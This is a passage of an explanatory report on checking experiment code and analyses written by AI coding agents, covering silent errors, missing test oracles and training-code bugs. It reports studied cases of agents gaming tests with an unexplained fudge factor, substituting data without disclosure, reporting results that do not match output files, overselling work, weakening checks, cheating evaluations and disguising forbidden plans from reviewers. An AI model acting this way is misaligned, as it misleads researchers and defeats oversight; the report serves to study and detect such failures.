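# Checking experiment code and analyses written by AI models

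## What does checking AI-written research code involve, and why is it hard?

Machine learning researchers test most of their ideas by running programs. These programs prepare data, train models, measure how the trained models behave, compute statistics and draw the graphs for papers. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, work the same way. A few years ago, researchers wrote nearly all of this code by hand. Now coding agents write much of it. Coding agents are AI models that write, run and revise code by themselves on a person's instructions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used examples.

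Checking AI-written research code means finding out whether its result answers the researcher's question. Crashes are easier to diagnose because the error message usually points near the fault. A silent error is a mistake that lets the code finish normally but makes its result wrong. Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026), in *AI is writing more research code*, give some everyday examples from economics. One command joins two tables even when several rows share an identifier, and may pair the wrong records. Another removes repeated identifiers by keeping whichever record comes first. Rerunning such code may well give the same wrong number, so reproducing a result doesn't show that it is correct. Singh and colleagues also cite a benchmark of econometric tasks in which every failure that remained once agents could run and revise their own code was silent.

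Researchers' use of coding agents varies widely by field, and AI companies use them much more. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March and found that 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The share was 39% among economists and 4% in education research. The study offered participants access to a paid Claude account, so it probably drew people who were already curious. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that Codex produced 99.8% of employees' output tokens (the word fragments that models generate) at OpenAI, compared with 63% at outside organisations. These last two figures overstate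 the amount of code, because Codex does other office work too.

Some agents already run alignment experiments from end to end. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a group of Claude agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and analysed the results to study whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, compared with about 23% for two human researchers who had worked on the problem earlier. People still chose the problem and the scoring rubric, and Anthropic says people are, for now, better at deciding "which results to trust".

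### One experiment, from data to figure

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether extra training on a few thousand polite refusals makes a small language model turn down harmful requests more often. The researcher writes two paragraphs telling an AI agent which model and examples to use and asking for a bar chart of refusals before and after the training. The specification of what the experiment should do includes these instructions and also the researcher's unwritten assumptions. For example, no test request should appear among the training examples, both versions of the model should get the same prompt, and a request that times out should not count as a refusal. The agent guesses whatever the instructions leave out.

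Checking begins with the data. The agent writes a script that downloads the examples, removes duplicates, converts each one to the model's chat format and sets some aside for testing. If the script makes that split before it removes near-duplicates, some test requests will closely match training examples, and the model will do well on them because it trained on almost the same requests. This is called data leakage, which means that a model gets information in training that it should not have when it is tested. Liu's *The Engineering Foundations in Empirical AI Safety* lists it as a common failure.

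For the training step, the agent writes a loop or, more often, a configuration file for an existing library. The file sets the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the length at which to cut off long examples. It also sets the loss mask, which determines which tokens count towards the loss that training reduces. If the mask is wrong, the model may learn to imitate the harmful requests as well as the refusals, even though the loss falls as expected.

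In the next step, evaluation, the agent's code sends several hundred test requests to the model before and after training and passes every reply to a scorer, which gives it a score. The crudest scorers search for a phrase. Liu points out that a scorer that looks for "cannot" will miss a model that answers "I will not help you". Training that only changed the model's wording from "will not" to "cannot" would then look like a gain in safety.

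The last scripts read the saved marks, average them, add error bars and draw the chart, but they can read the wrong file. Liu imagines a researcher who opens `results_final_v2.csv` thinking it holds the latest run, when it dates from three weeks earlier, before a critical bug fix. An agent's plotting script can make the same mistake. The resulting chart might show refusals rising from 40% before training to 85% after, with no sign that the data is out of date.

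To see where those two numbers came from, the researcher needs the transcript, the full record of what a model or agent read, wrote and ran, because the finished code does not show it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that an agent trying to reproduce a published result can leave behind the same repository whether it obtained the published number or only wrote plausible code. Of the systems in the survey, 83% release their code, but only 38% release execution traces and random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices so that someone else can repeat the run.

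### The missing answer key

A programmer can test a sales tax function by working out the tax on a £10 purchase by hand and comparing it with the function's output. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a test like this needs an input and a judgement of whether the output is correct. The judgement comes from a test oracle, which is an independent source of the right answer. Research code rarely has an oracle for its main result. If an experiment produces a result of 85%, nobody can look up whether that is correct, because the experiment was run to find a number that nobody knew.

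This kind of problem predates coding agents. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a systematic review, found that 30% of the studies it covered reported it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) describes a second difference from ordinary software, which is that scientists tend to discover what their code needs to do as the research progresses. There may therefore be no settled specification to test against either.

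Researchers can build small oracles in the form of sanity checks, which are quick tests whose correct outcome they know in advance. In the refusal experiment, the researcher could mark twenty replies by hand and see whether the scorer agrees, or run the untrained model through the evaluation twice under two names and check that the two bars are nearly level. Each check rules out one way the 85% figure could be wrong, but neither establishes that it is right.

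Until someone has checked the code, a surprising number may be a discovery or a bug, and in alignment research the two can look alike. Liu gives the example of an experiment on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its scoring to earn a high mark without doing the task. If a bug makes the reward always zero, the model has nothing to learn from and behaves at random, which looks to an observer as if it is declining to cheat.

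Agents often write the tests as well as the code, but *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a test suite from the same process that wrote the code inherits its assumptions. For example, an agent that assumes refusals contain the word "cannot" will probably write test replies that contain it, and its scorer will pass them. Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* that even if separate models write the code and the tests, their failures may coincide when the models are similar.

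Many agent-written tests check very little. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) classified 86,156 changes that five coding agents had made to test files in public software projects. In 80.2% of them, the oracle (the part of a test that decides whether the code behaved correctly) was weak or absent. Some tests ran the code without checking its output, and others checked only that some output existed. The 80.2% figure probably overstates the problem, because a changed file may already have contained proper checks. Among newly created test files, the share with a strong oracle ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The agents date from December 2024 to July 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

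Code can match a reliable reference in every test and still be wrong. Nguyen (2026), in *Physics Is All You Need?*, describes 12 working days of supervising Claude Code while it built a program to predict how galaxies cluster. Nguyen, a physicist, had an established program whose output the new one had to match, which most researchers lack. Late in the project, two of the nine outputs were still off by 1 to 2%. The agent searched for a multiplier that would bring all nine within 1%, found that 0.27 worked, and committed the change with every test passing. But 0.27 corresponded to no quantity in the theory. The agent had tuned it to the one set of cosmological parameters in the tests, and the predictions would have been wrong for any other set. Nguyen caught the error by asking what the number stood for. The project's written rules prohibited fudge factors, but the agent had treated 0.27 as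 an ordinary free parameter in a formula.

This is only one project, but an informative one. Passing tests show only that code meets the tested conditions on the tested inputs. The oracle, which judges whether the results are correct, also needs testing. *ASCEND* (2026), a system of agents for scientific computing, tested its checker by planting ten defects in a program. The checker detected six on the first pass. Three of the four misses were due to mistakes in how the defects were planted. The fourth was a real failure by the checker. A run had silently dropped from double to single precision, which keeps about half as many digits, and the checker had loosened its own tolerance to match. Testing the checker only on correct code would not have revealed this failure.

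An oracle also can't determine whether the specification was the right one, a limit that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* stresses too. For example, a test suite that covers only harmful requests won't reveal whether the newly trained model also refuses harmless ones. Researchers disagree about whether good enough tests make it unnecessary to understand the code.

### Which results get a second look

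Tests leave many questions open, so a lot depends on when a researcher decides to recheck the work. In the blog post *Error detection bias in research*, the author describes several times when an unexpected result led them to comb through their analysis code, where they sometimes found a mistake. An expected result doesn't prompt this search. *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024) describes the same habit in experimental computing, where researchers readily accept a benchmark that confirms their idea but scrutinize one that contradicts it. In the refusal experiment, most people would immediately check the scorer after a drop from 40% to 30%, but would put a rise to 85% in their slides without checking.

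Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested this on applicants for research jobs at the World Bank. The applicants first read about six real trials of a type of teaching programme, all with positive effects. They then analysed data from an invented trial in which a test score of 99 meant the score was missing, as the data dictionary explained. Applicants who left the 99s in first got a wrong result that was randomly assigned to be either a clear benefit, as the earlier trials suggested, or a clear harm. The effect was roughly zero with the 99s removed.

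When the wrong answer matched expectations, 7.8% of the applicants noticed the problem. When it did not, the share was about 1.4 percentage points higher, a relative increase of almost a fifth. The evidence for that difference is thin. Its p-value is about 0.05, and the estimate relies on a second question that Ferman and Finamor decided to use only afterwards. The comparison they had planned beforehand gave a smaller difference that chance could easily explain. An expected result is also not quite the same as a welcome one, and they offer the extension to favourable results only as a conjecture. Perhaps more sobering, more than nine in ten applicants missed the error on the first question whether or not the wrong answer matched expectations, even though the files they had received included an explanation of the 99s.

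Coding agents may make the imbalance worse. An agent will revise and rerun an analysis for as long as the researcher objects to the answer, and researchers tend to stop objecting when the answer looks right.

### Code that fails quietly

Programmers who work with coding agents often report one kind of silent error, in which the code continues when it should stop. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) argues that this is typical of AI-written code. The simplest form is the swallowed exception. A program raises an exception to signal that an operation has failed, but code can catch the exception and continue as if nothing had happened. In the refusal experiment, a request to the trained model times out, and the code catches the exception and records a refusal because no harmful text came back.

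Undisclosed fallbacks are a similar problem. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) uses the label "silent fallback" for code that, among other things, substitutes a default for a missing or malformed input. A script that cannot find the trained model might load the original one instead, and the chart would then wrongly show that training had no effect. Optimistic default values cause similar errors, such as when a scorer returns "safe" for a reply it cannot read. Tests that cover only the easy case, where every file exists and every reply arrives, do not catch these problems.

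Parris suggests that the pattern comes from training on human feedback, because raters penalize a crash more heavily than a wrong answer that raises no error, so the model learns to avoid crashes. To look for the pattern, Parris built a scanner with 15 checks, 13 of them automatic, and ran it on 955 files that the records attribute to AI agents and 955 human-written files matched by language and size. The AI files averaged 0.435 high-severity findings per file and the human files 0.242, a ratio of 1.8. The ratio was 2.3 in Python, the main language of machine learning research, although an earlier, smaller comparison had found no difference in Python.

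The results varied by type of failure. The scanner counted 263 exception-handling failures in the AI files and 185 in the human ones. The counts were about the same for fallbacks (33 and 35) and ambiguous return values (30 and 32). Human programmers did worse on background tasks that run without supervision. In an audit of six AI-assisted systems, Parris found many tests that covered only the easy case, but the audit had no human-written code for comparison. So far, the evidence supports the claim about swallowed exceptions but little else.

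Parris's evidence has other weaknesses. The scanner is Parris's own, its severity ratings are rules of thumb, and some of the code it flags is deliberate. The files come from general software rather than experiments. Nobody has yet compared models before and after training on human feedback, which is the comparison needed to support the explanation. A researcher checking a chart can use the finding without the explanation. A text search for the places where code catches exceptions takes a minute, and any of them could be turning a failed step into data.

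## How often do AI agents get experiments wrong without saying so?

Published failure rates for AI agents doing research or coding work range from about 2% to 77%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the studies count. Some count errors in the code, such as a script that scores a model on the wrong data. Others count misleading reports, such as an agent saying that all tests passed when it never ran them. Either problem can occur without the other. An agent may accurately report the output of buggy code, or it may run sound code once on a small dataset and present the result as a general finding. Rereading the code may expose the bug, but finding the exaggeration requires comparing the agent's summary with its transcript.

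### Errors that the agent's own tests catch

Finished code understates how many mistakes an agent makes, because the agent has already fixed some of them. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, recovered those mistakes from the full session logs of one project. Claude models wrote all of Extractor, a 21,000-line Python tool that works out the message formats inside Apple's compiled software, and a test suite of about the same length. A user guided the work with 678 instructions over several weeks. In 14.3% of code-generation events, Claude introduced a real error that its tests caught before the code was committed.

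Tests caught all of these errors, so none was silent, and the count leaves out any errors the tests missed. About one in seven first drafts contained a mistake, but this is a rough guide because it comes from one project with one user and a large test suite. A researcher who asks for a quick analysis script without tests gets the first draft, including any mistakes that tests would have caught.

### Experiments that stray from their instructions

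Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for faults in the design of experiments as well as in the code. In September 2025 they tested two open-source AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which chain language models together to take a project from idea to finished paper. The AI Scientist v2 used OpenAI's o3-mini to write code. The researchers invented a task so that no model could have seen it in training. Each item is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles", determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject".

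To test Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 for data leakage, researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A valid method could then score no more than about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would mean that the system had seen the test answers or had tested on other data. In 20 runs each, neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes tested on other data. Agent Laboratory used only part of the dataset in one run and made up synthetic data in another, and it disclosed neither change in its papers. The reason recorded in the logs was faster training or prototyping. The AI Scientist v2 cut down the dataset or generated its own in five runs, and did not always disclose the change in its papers. Four of those runs reported accuracies between 97% and 100%, although the flipped labels should have limited accuracy to about 70% or 80%. A run with an undisclosed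 change fails in two ways, because the code departs from the specification and the paper leaves that out.

The other three tests concerned choices that a researcher could easily miss, because the code can be correct whichever option the system picks. In the test of benchmark choice, each system had to pick four of 20 datasets, which were divided into five tiers of difficulty. The instructions listed the best score so far on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. Agent Laboratory picked the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, regardless of how the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 leaned towards easy datasets. The easiest tier accounted for 47.1% of its choices, compared with 18.0% when Luo and colleagues left the best scores out of the instructions.

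To test for metric misuse, the researchers defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to strings with many shapes and the other to strings with many colours. They then corrupted the test labels so that one measure looked worse than the other. Neither system consistently reported the measure that looked better. But Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs, sometimes substituting another, such as training loss.

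The clearest bias was in how the systems chose among finished experiments. Both systems produce several candidate experiments and use an automatic scoring step to choose which to develop or report. If that step has access to the test scores, it will tend to favour candidates that did well on the test set by luck, and the reported result will be too high. Luo and colleagues took sets of five finished experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the strongest training and validation results now had the worst test result. This should not have affected the choice. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 picked the strongest candidate in 82.0% of trials and never picked the weakest. Afterwards, it picked the strongest in 31.5% and the weakest in 49.0%. Agent Laboratory picked the strongest candidate in 78.5% of trials before the reversal and 43.5% afterwards.

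The models in these systems are now old, so the exact rates are probably a poor guide to current agents. The selection bias may persist with newer models, because it comes partly from how the systems are built. A stronger model in the same scoring step would still see the test scores.

Luo and colleagues also measured how much easier the faults are to detect with the logs and code. Their reviewer was an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each of the four faults, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault. With only the paper, it was right 51.4% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74.0% of the time. It caught 78.3% of the faulty projects instead of 47.0%, and wrongly flagged 30.0% of the sound ones instead of 44.3%. Accuracy improved most for data leakage, from 45.5% to 80.0%. The 80.0% may be too high, because the systems had not leaked data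 and the researchers had to create the examples by altering the code and changing the logs to match.

### Reports that claim more than the work supports

Comparing a paper's numbers with the saved results is the most direct way to catch a misleading paper. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* for 117 papers written entirely by agents. Their setup, ResearchArena, gave computer science topics to Claude Code running Opus 4.6, Codex running GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code running K2.5. The agents did everything from coming up with the idea to writing the paper. Each agent made three attempts at each of 13 topics, producing 39 papers. Two of the researchers then read each paper alongside its code and output files.

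Reported results failed to match the output files in 2 of Codex's papers (5%), 12 of Claude Code's (31%) and 30 of Kimi Code's (77%). Zhang and colleagues call these results fabricated, but a mismatch alone doesn't show whether the agent invented a number or copied it from an earlier run. Codex had the lowest rate, but many of its papers were pilot studies too small to answer their research questions. Kimi Code spent the least time on each paper, 4.1 hours compared with 13.0 for Claude Code.

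The papers' flaws were hard to see from the text alone. An automated reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the 5.42 it gave human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewing agents that could also open the code and logs scored Claude Code's papers 0.85 points lower on average. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference.

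AI agents can do competent engineering and still fail to produce a good paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

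Researchers usually see an agent's claims in conversation before there is a paper. Leith split Claude's replies during the Extractor project into separate claims and used language models to check each one against the project's code and records. Between a fifth and a quarter of the replies contained at least one factual error. Claude was right 94.3% of the time when it reported or verified a fact, 89.3% when it diagnosed the cause of a problem and 79.4% when it proposed a design fix. So it was less reliable when explaining an odd result than when reporting what the code did.

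The research organisation Transluce studied agents' claims on a much larger scale in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which covers 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce staff's own work. An AI judge, Claude Opus 5, checked for overselling, which Transluce defines as leaving the user with a materially better picture of the work than the transcript supports. It found overselling in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of the staff sessions, with severe cases in 1.8% and 0.1%.

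In one mild case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. In a severe case, an agent had to ask the user a series of planning questions, but the tool was broken and all sixteen answers came back empty. The agent recorded a specific choice for each one and saved the list as the user's decisions. In an experiment, an agent could fill in a missing specification the same way, and the researcher would appear to have approved it.

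The 34.7% figure includes sessions in which the agent corrected itself a few messages later, which raises the rate. Transluce also found misleading omissions hard to detect, which lowers it. A second model checked the severe verdicts but not the mild ones, so the 1.8% figure is more reliable. Most of the sessions involve ordinary software rather than experiments, and the sixfold gap between the two collections suggests that the rate depends heavily on who is using the agent and for what.

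Transluce also counted sessions where an agent weakened a check on its own work without permission, for example by skipping a required review or loosening a failing test. The judge found this in 14.7% of SWE-chat sessions, with 1.9% severe. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases, possibly because that user's instructions included unusually explicit review rules for the agent to break.

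### Cheating on the score

Some wrong results come from agents that find a way to score well without doing the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives them software and research tasks and records how long people take to do the same work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. The figure comes from a February and March 2026 assessment. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the assessment drew on tests of public models and of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

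METR's figure is the share of apparent successes in which the agent cheated, so it is unusually relevant to someone deciding whether to believe a good result. If an agent appeared to succeed in 25 of 100 runs and had cheated in four of those 25, the rate would be 16% of successes but 4% of all runs.

Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a much lower figure. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes, and sent the result to a separate evaluator for scoring. An AI monitor that later read the transcripts flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods (2.4%) as cheating.

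In 26 of the 39 cases, the agent reran the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. This is after-the-fact selection again, and checking the code for bugs would not reveal it. In ten cases the agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the reviewer wouldn't recognize it. Some cases fall into more than one group. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a method that Chen and colleagues reported.

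The 2.4% figure comes from agents working under heavy precautions. Before each training run, a monitor read the code and blocked any method that used benchmark data or differed materially from its written description. The agent had to submit that description before it saw any results, and the operating system blocked its access to some of the test data. Most researchers who ask an agent for an experiment use none of these precautions. The figure also counts only cheating, not honest mistakes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

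### Why the rates don't combine

The table sets the main figures side by side. Each row has a different denominator.

| Source | Agents | What one case is | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leith | Claude, in one project | One event of generating code | An error that the tests caught | 14.3% |
| Luo and colleagues | The AI Scientist v2 with o3-mini | One run of the leakage test | Using partial or invented data | 5 of 20 |
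| Zhang and colleagues | Codex, Claude Code, Kimi Code | One paper | Results that do not match the output files | 5%, 31%, 77% |
| Transluce | Mostly Claude Opus 4.6 | One SWE-chat session | Overselling | 34.7% |
| METR | Leading models of early 2026 | One apparent success on a task of over eight hours | Cheating | At least 16% |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | One proposed training method | Cheating | 2.4% |

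An error rate can change greatly depending on whether errors are counted by reply or by session. The Extractor project had 678 instructions spread over 25 sessions, or about 27 per session. If one reply in five contains an error, nearly every session of that length will contain at least one, so Leith's figure would be close to 100% if counted by session. It would also be a much broader measure than Transluce's 34.7%, which leaves out errors that would not mislead a reasonable user.

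The studies also use different tasks and judges. Two people can settle whether a paper matches its output file by comparing them, but whether an agent oversold its work depends on the rubric and the model that applies it. An average across the table would mostly reflect how many cases each study included.

None of these studies measures how often a finished, plausible result is wrong because of an unnoticed error, which is what a researcher who has just received a chart from an agent would most like to know. Leith counts errors that tests found, Transluce and METR count conduct that shows up in a transcript, and Zhang and colleagues count papers that contradict their own files. None of these counts would include a script that computes the wrong quantity, saves it and accurately reports the saved value.

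### Newer models and longer tasks

There is little evidence on whether silent errors are becoming rarer, because these studies did not give the same experiments to successive generations of models and count the errors. In Transluce's breakdown by model, overselling rates were mostly lower for newer models, but Transluce warns that comparisons between the models are unreliable. The judge found overselling in 54.5% of sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 39.6% with Sonnet 4.6, about 34% with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and 17.4% with Opus 4.7. The Opus 4.7 figure is only eight sessions out of 46, and people use different models for different jobs.

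When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on software tasks at a higher rate than any other publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and at more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The model's apparent ability therefore depended mainly on whether anyone had checked how it succeeded. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

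Longer tasks can also make results less reliable even as models become more careful. Suppose, for illustration, that each step of an experiment has an independent 1% chance of introducing an error that nobody notices. An experiment with 100 steps then has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance of containing at least one, or about 63%. If a better model halves the risk per step but takes on experiments with 400 steps, the chance rises to 1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real agents fix some of their mistakes, as Claude did in Extractor. Still, researchers may see fewer errors in each piece of code they read while more of their finished experiments contain one.

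## What goes wrong silently in training code, and which tests reveal it?

Mistakes in training code are hard to notice because a model can learn to work around them. Andrej Karpathy's blog post *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) describes a program that mirrors some training images but not their labels. The network may learn to recognise mirrored images and flip its answers for them, so it still performs fairly well. Karpathy warns that most misconfigured networks train without an error message and end up slightly worse. In an experiment, this drop in performance can be as large as the effect the researcher wants to measure.

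### Tokens, loss and masks

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and 0.1 gives 2.30. The training program averages this loss over a batch of examples and computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the average would change with each of the model's parameters. Its optimizer then uses the gradient to update the parameters, and the cycle repeats with the next batch.

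The examples in a batch differ in length, but the hardware processes them as a rectangular grid, so the code fills the shorter rows with dummy tokens called padding. The attention mask marks the padding so the model ignores it. The causal mask stops each position from using the tokens after it, since those are what the model has to predict. The loss mask selects the tokens that count towards the loss. In the refusal experiment, it should include the refusals and leave out the harmful requests.

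Suppose a training example has a prompt of 240 tokens with an average loss of 1.0 and an answer of 60 tokens with an average loss of 2.0. If the prompt is correctly masked out of the loss, the reported loss is 2.0. Without the mask, it is (240 × 1.0 + 60 × 2.0) / 300 = 1.2. The faulty run looks better than the correct one, although 80% of the tokens it trains on should have been masked. Some researchers include the prompt in the loss on purpose, so a library cannot treat a missing mask as an error.

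You can test the mask by taking a batch just before it enters the model and printing, as text, only the tokens that count toward the loss. Karpathy recommends inspecting data at this point because any earlier copy may differ from what the model receives. In the refusal experiment, the printout should contain each refusal in full and nothing from the request. Checking three typical examples will miss a mask that fails only on conversations with several turns, or on examples so long that the code cut off the whole answer. It helps to also print the longest examples and check how many examples in the dataset have no tokens that count toward the loss.

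The printout also reveals a smaller mask error. A model learns to stop writing by predicting a special end-of-text token after each answer. Many models have no separate padding token, so programmers often reuse the end-of-text token as padding. If the loss mask then excludes every token that matches the padding, it also excludes the real end-of-text tokens, and the model isn't trained to stop. The loss hardly changes, because only one token per answer is missing, but the trained model's replies may run on to the length limit. A model in the refusal experiment might decline, keep writing and end up answering the request. In the printout, the last token counted in the loss for every complete answer should be the end-of-text token. Checking that the trained model stops by itself is less reliable, because a chat model that already knew how to stop may still do so after a short training run.

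A wrong chat template can be hard to spot in the printed answers, because the fault is in the text around them. The template turns a conversation into a single string, using markers for the start and end of each turn, and these markers differ between model families. If the training script uses one template and the evaluation script another, a model being trained to refuse learns to do so in a format that the test doesn't use, and the training seems to have had little effect. To catch this, one can print a whole training example and a whole test prompt, including the markers, and compare both with the output of the template published with the model.

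Comparing the two scripts only with each other would miss a wrong template that both use. With that template, the original model has to answer in an unfamiliar format that the trained model has seen in training, so part of the rise in the chart would come from learning the format.

### Predicting the wrong token

If the causal mask fails, the model can copy the next token instead of predicting it. The training loss drops towards zero, which looks like excellent progress, but the generated text is poor because a model writing new text has no next token to copy. The test is to run a sentence through the model, change a later token and run it again. The outputs at positions before the change should stay the same, apart from tiny rounding differences. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, has to be off, or the outputs will vary anyway. Karpathy's version uses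 gradients to list which inputs affect a given output.

Neither version covers examples that share a sequence. Training code often packs several short examples into one long sequence to save computing time, and a causal mask alone lets tokens in the second example attend to the first. To catch this, the researcher has to change a token in the first example and check that the outputs for the second don't change.

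Labels can also be off by one. The model learns to predict the next token at each position, so the code has to shift the labels by one place. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many researchers use for training, does this inside the model. A coding agent that overlooks this may write a data script that shifts them again. In "The cat sat on the mat", the model should learn to predict "cat" after "The", but with two shifts it learns to predict "sat". The loss still falls, because the token after next is partly predictable, but it levels off too high, and the model generates garbled sentences.

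Printing the labels from the data script shows only the first shift. A better test is to calculate a pretrained model's loss on an ordinary paragraph directly from its output probabilities, with the shift written out by hand, and compare it with the loss from the training code. A double shift makes the training code's loss much larger. With no shift, the model receives each target as its input, and the loss collapses as it does with a broken causal mask. Changing a later token would not reveal the missing shift, because the mask works.

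To test padding, the researcher runs a short example alone and then in a batch with a longer one, so that the code has to pad it, and checks that the outputs agree. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, ran related checks on hundreds of models from popular libraries. Three Hugging Face models (YOSO, MRA and CPM-Ant) ignored the attention mask, so padding changed their predictions. The image model GCViT mixed up data from different images, so its prediction for one image depended on which others were in the batch. The cause was a single command that repeated data in the wrong order. Gwardys points out that neither the loss curve nor the accuracy curve would have revealed this bug. These checks find information that crosses between examples, but not data that the code has scrambled within one example.

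The side of the row that gets the padding also matters. A model generates text by continuing from the end of the row, so padding there can separate the prompt from the reply. *On ML Experiments*, a first-hand account of using Claude Code to replicate machine learning papers, mentions the choice between left and right padding as a small decision that can significantly change results.

### Parameters that never update

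A training loop can run to the end without changing the model. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces one such case, in which a user adapted a working program to run on several GPUs, the chips used for training. The multi-GPU wrapper replaced the model's parameters with new ones after the user had already given the old ones to the optimizer. The optimizer had nothing useful to update, so the model stopped learning. In the refusal experiment, the same bug would make the two bars the same height.

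A flat loss curve usually reveals that a model isn't training at all, but partial failures are harder to notice. If a programmer replaces a model's last layer after creating the optimizer, the new layer stays at its random starting values because the optimizer doesn't update it. The loss still falls because the rest of the network adapts to that layer.

A researcher can test whether the right parameters are training by saving a copy of them, taking a training step and comparing. All the parameters that should train must have changed, and those the researcher froze must be identical. A single step can give false alarms, because some layers start at zero and block the gradient to their neighbours at first. LoRA, a popular method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, starts this way, so half of its parameters may not move until the second step. An older set of checks that relied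 on a single step raised alarms on 18% of the healthy models in Gwardys's main test. The comparison also can't show whether the parameters moved in a useful direction, so a model that trains on the wrong tokens will still pass.

### A loss averaged the wrong way

When a large batch doesn't fit in a GPU's memory, gradient accumulation can process several small batches and add up their gradients before updating the model. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* gives an example in which four batches of 8 replace one batch of 32. The result should be the same as with the large batch, but that depends on how the code averages.

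If one small batch has 10 counted tokens with an average loss of 4 and another has 90 with an average loss of 1, the average loss per token is (10 × 4 + 90 × 1) / 100 = 1.3. Code that averages within each batch and then averages the two results gets (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5. The gradients are wrong in the same way, because each token in the first batch gets nine times the weight of a token in the second.

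This error went uncorrected in widely used training software for years. According to *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) by Unsloth, a company that makes training software, someone first reported it in 2021 and another user rediscovered it in October 2024. Unsloth then trained a model on the same data with an effective batch size of 16, divided in different ways, and found that training loss rose with the number of pieces. Higher precision made no difference, which counted against the popular theory that rounding was the cause. When Unsloth removed the division by the number of tokens, the loss curves matched, which showed that the fault was in that step. The fix was to count the tokens in all the small batches first and divide by the total. Hugging Face corrected its own training code in October 2024.

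People almost certainly wrote the code, since the error predates coding agents, though the post does not name the programmers. Unsloth showed that the error changed the trained weights as well as the reported loss, but did not measure how much worse the resulting models performed. Unsloth also argues that the error always raises the loss, but its proof assumes that every sequence has the same total loss. If the 10 tokens have a loss of 1 and the 90 have a loss of 4, the true average is 3.7 and the faulty average is again 2.5, which is too low.

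The researcher can test for this by running the same examples as one batch and as several small ones, with dropout off, and comparing the losses and gradients. The examples have to differ in length, because if the small batches have equal numbers of counted tokens, the two averages agree and the faulty code passes. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, a user found the cause by working through a pair of sequences with 7 and 10 tokens.

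Giving each sequence equal weight, rather than each token, is also defensible. The training service Fireworks AI divides by the number of tokens by default but also lets users divide by the number of sequences, which gives short answers as much weight as long ones. The specification should state which one the experiment uses, because an agent will otherwise use the library's default.

### Quick tests before a long run

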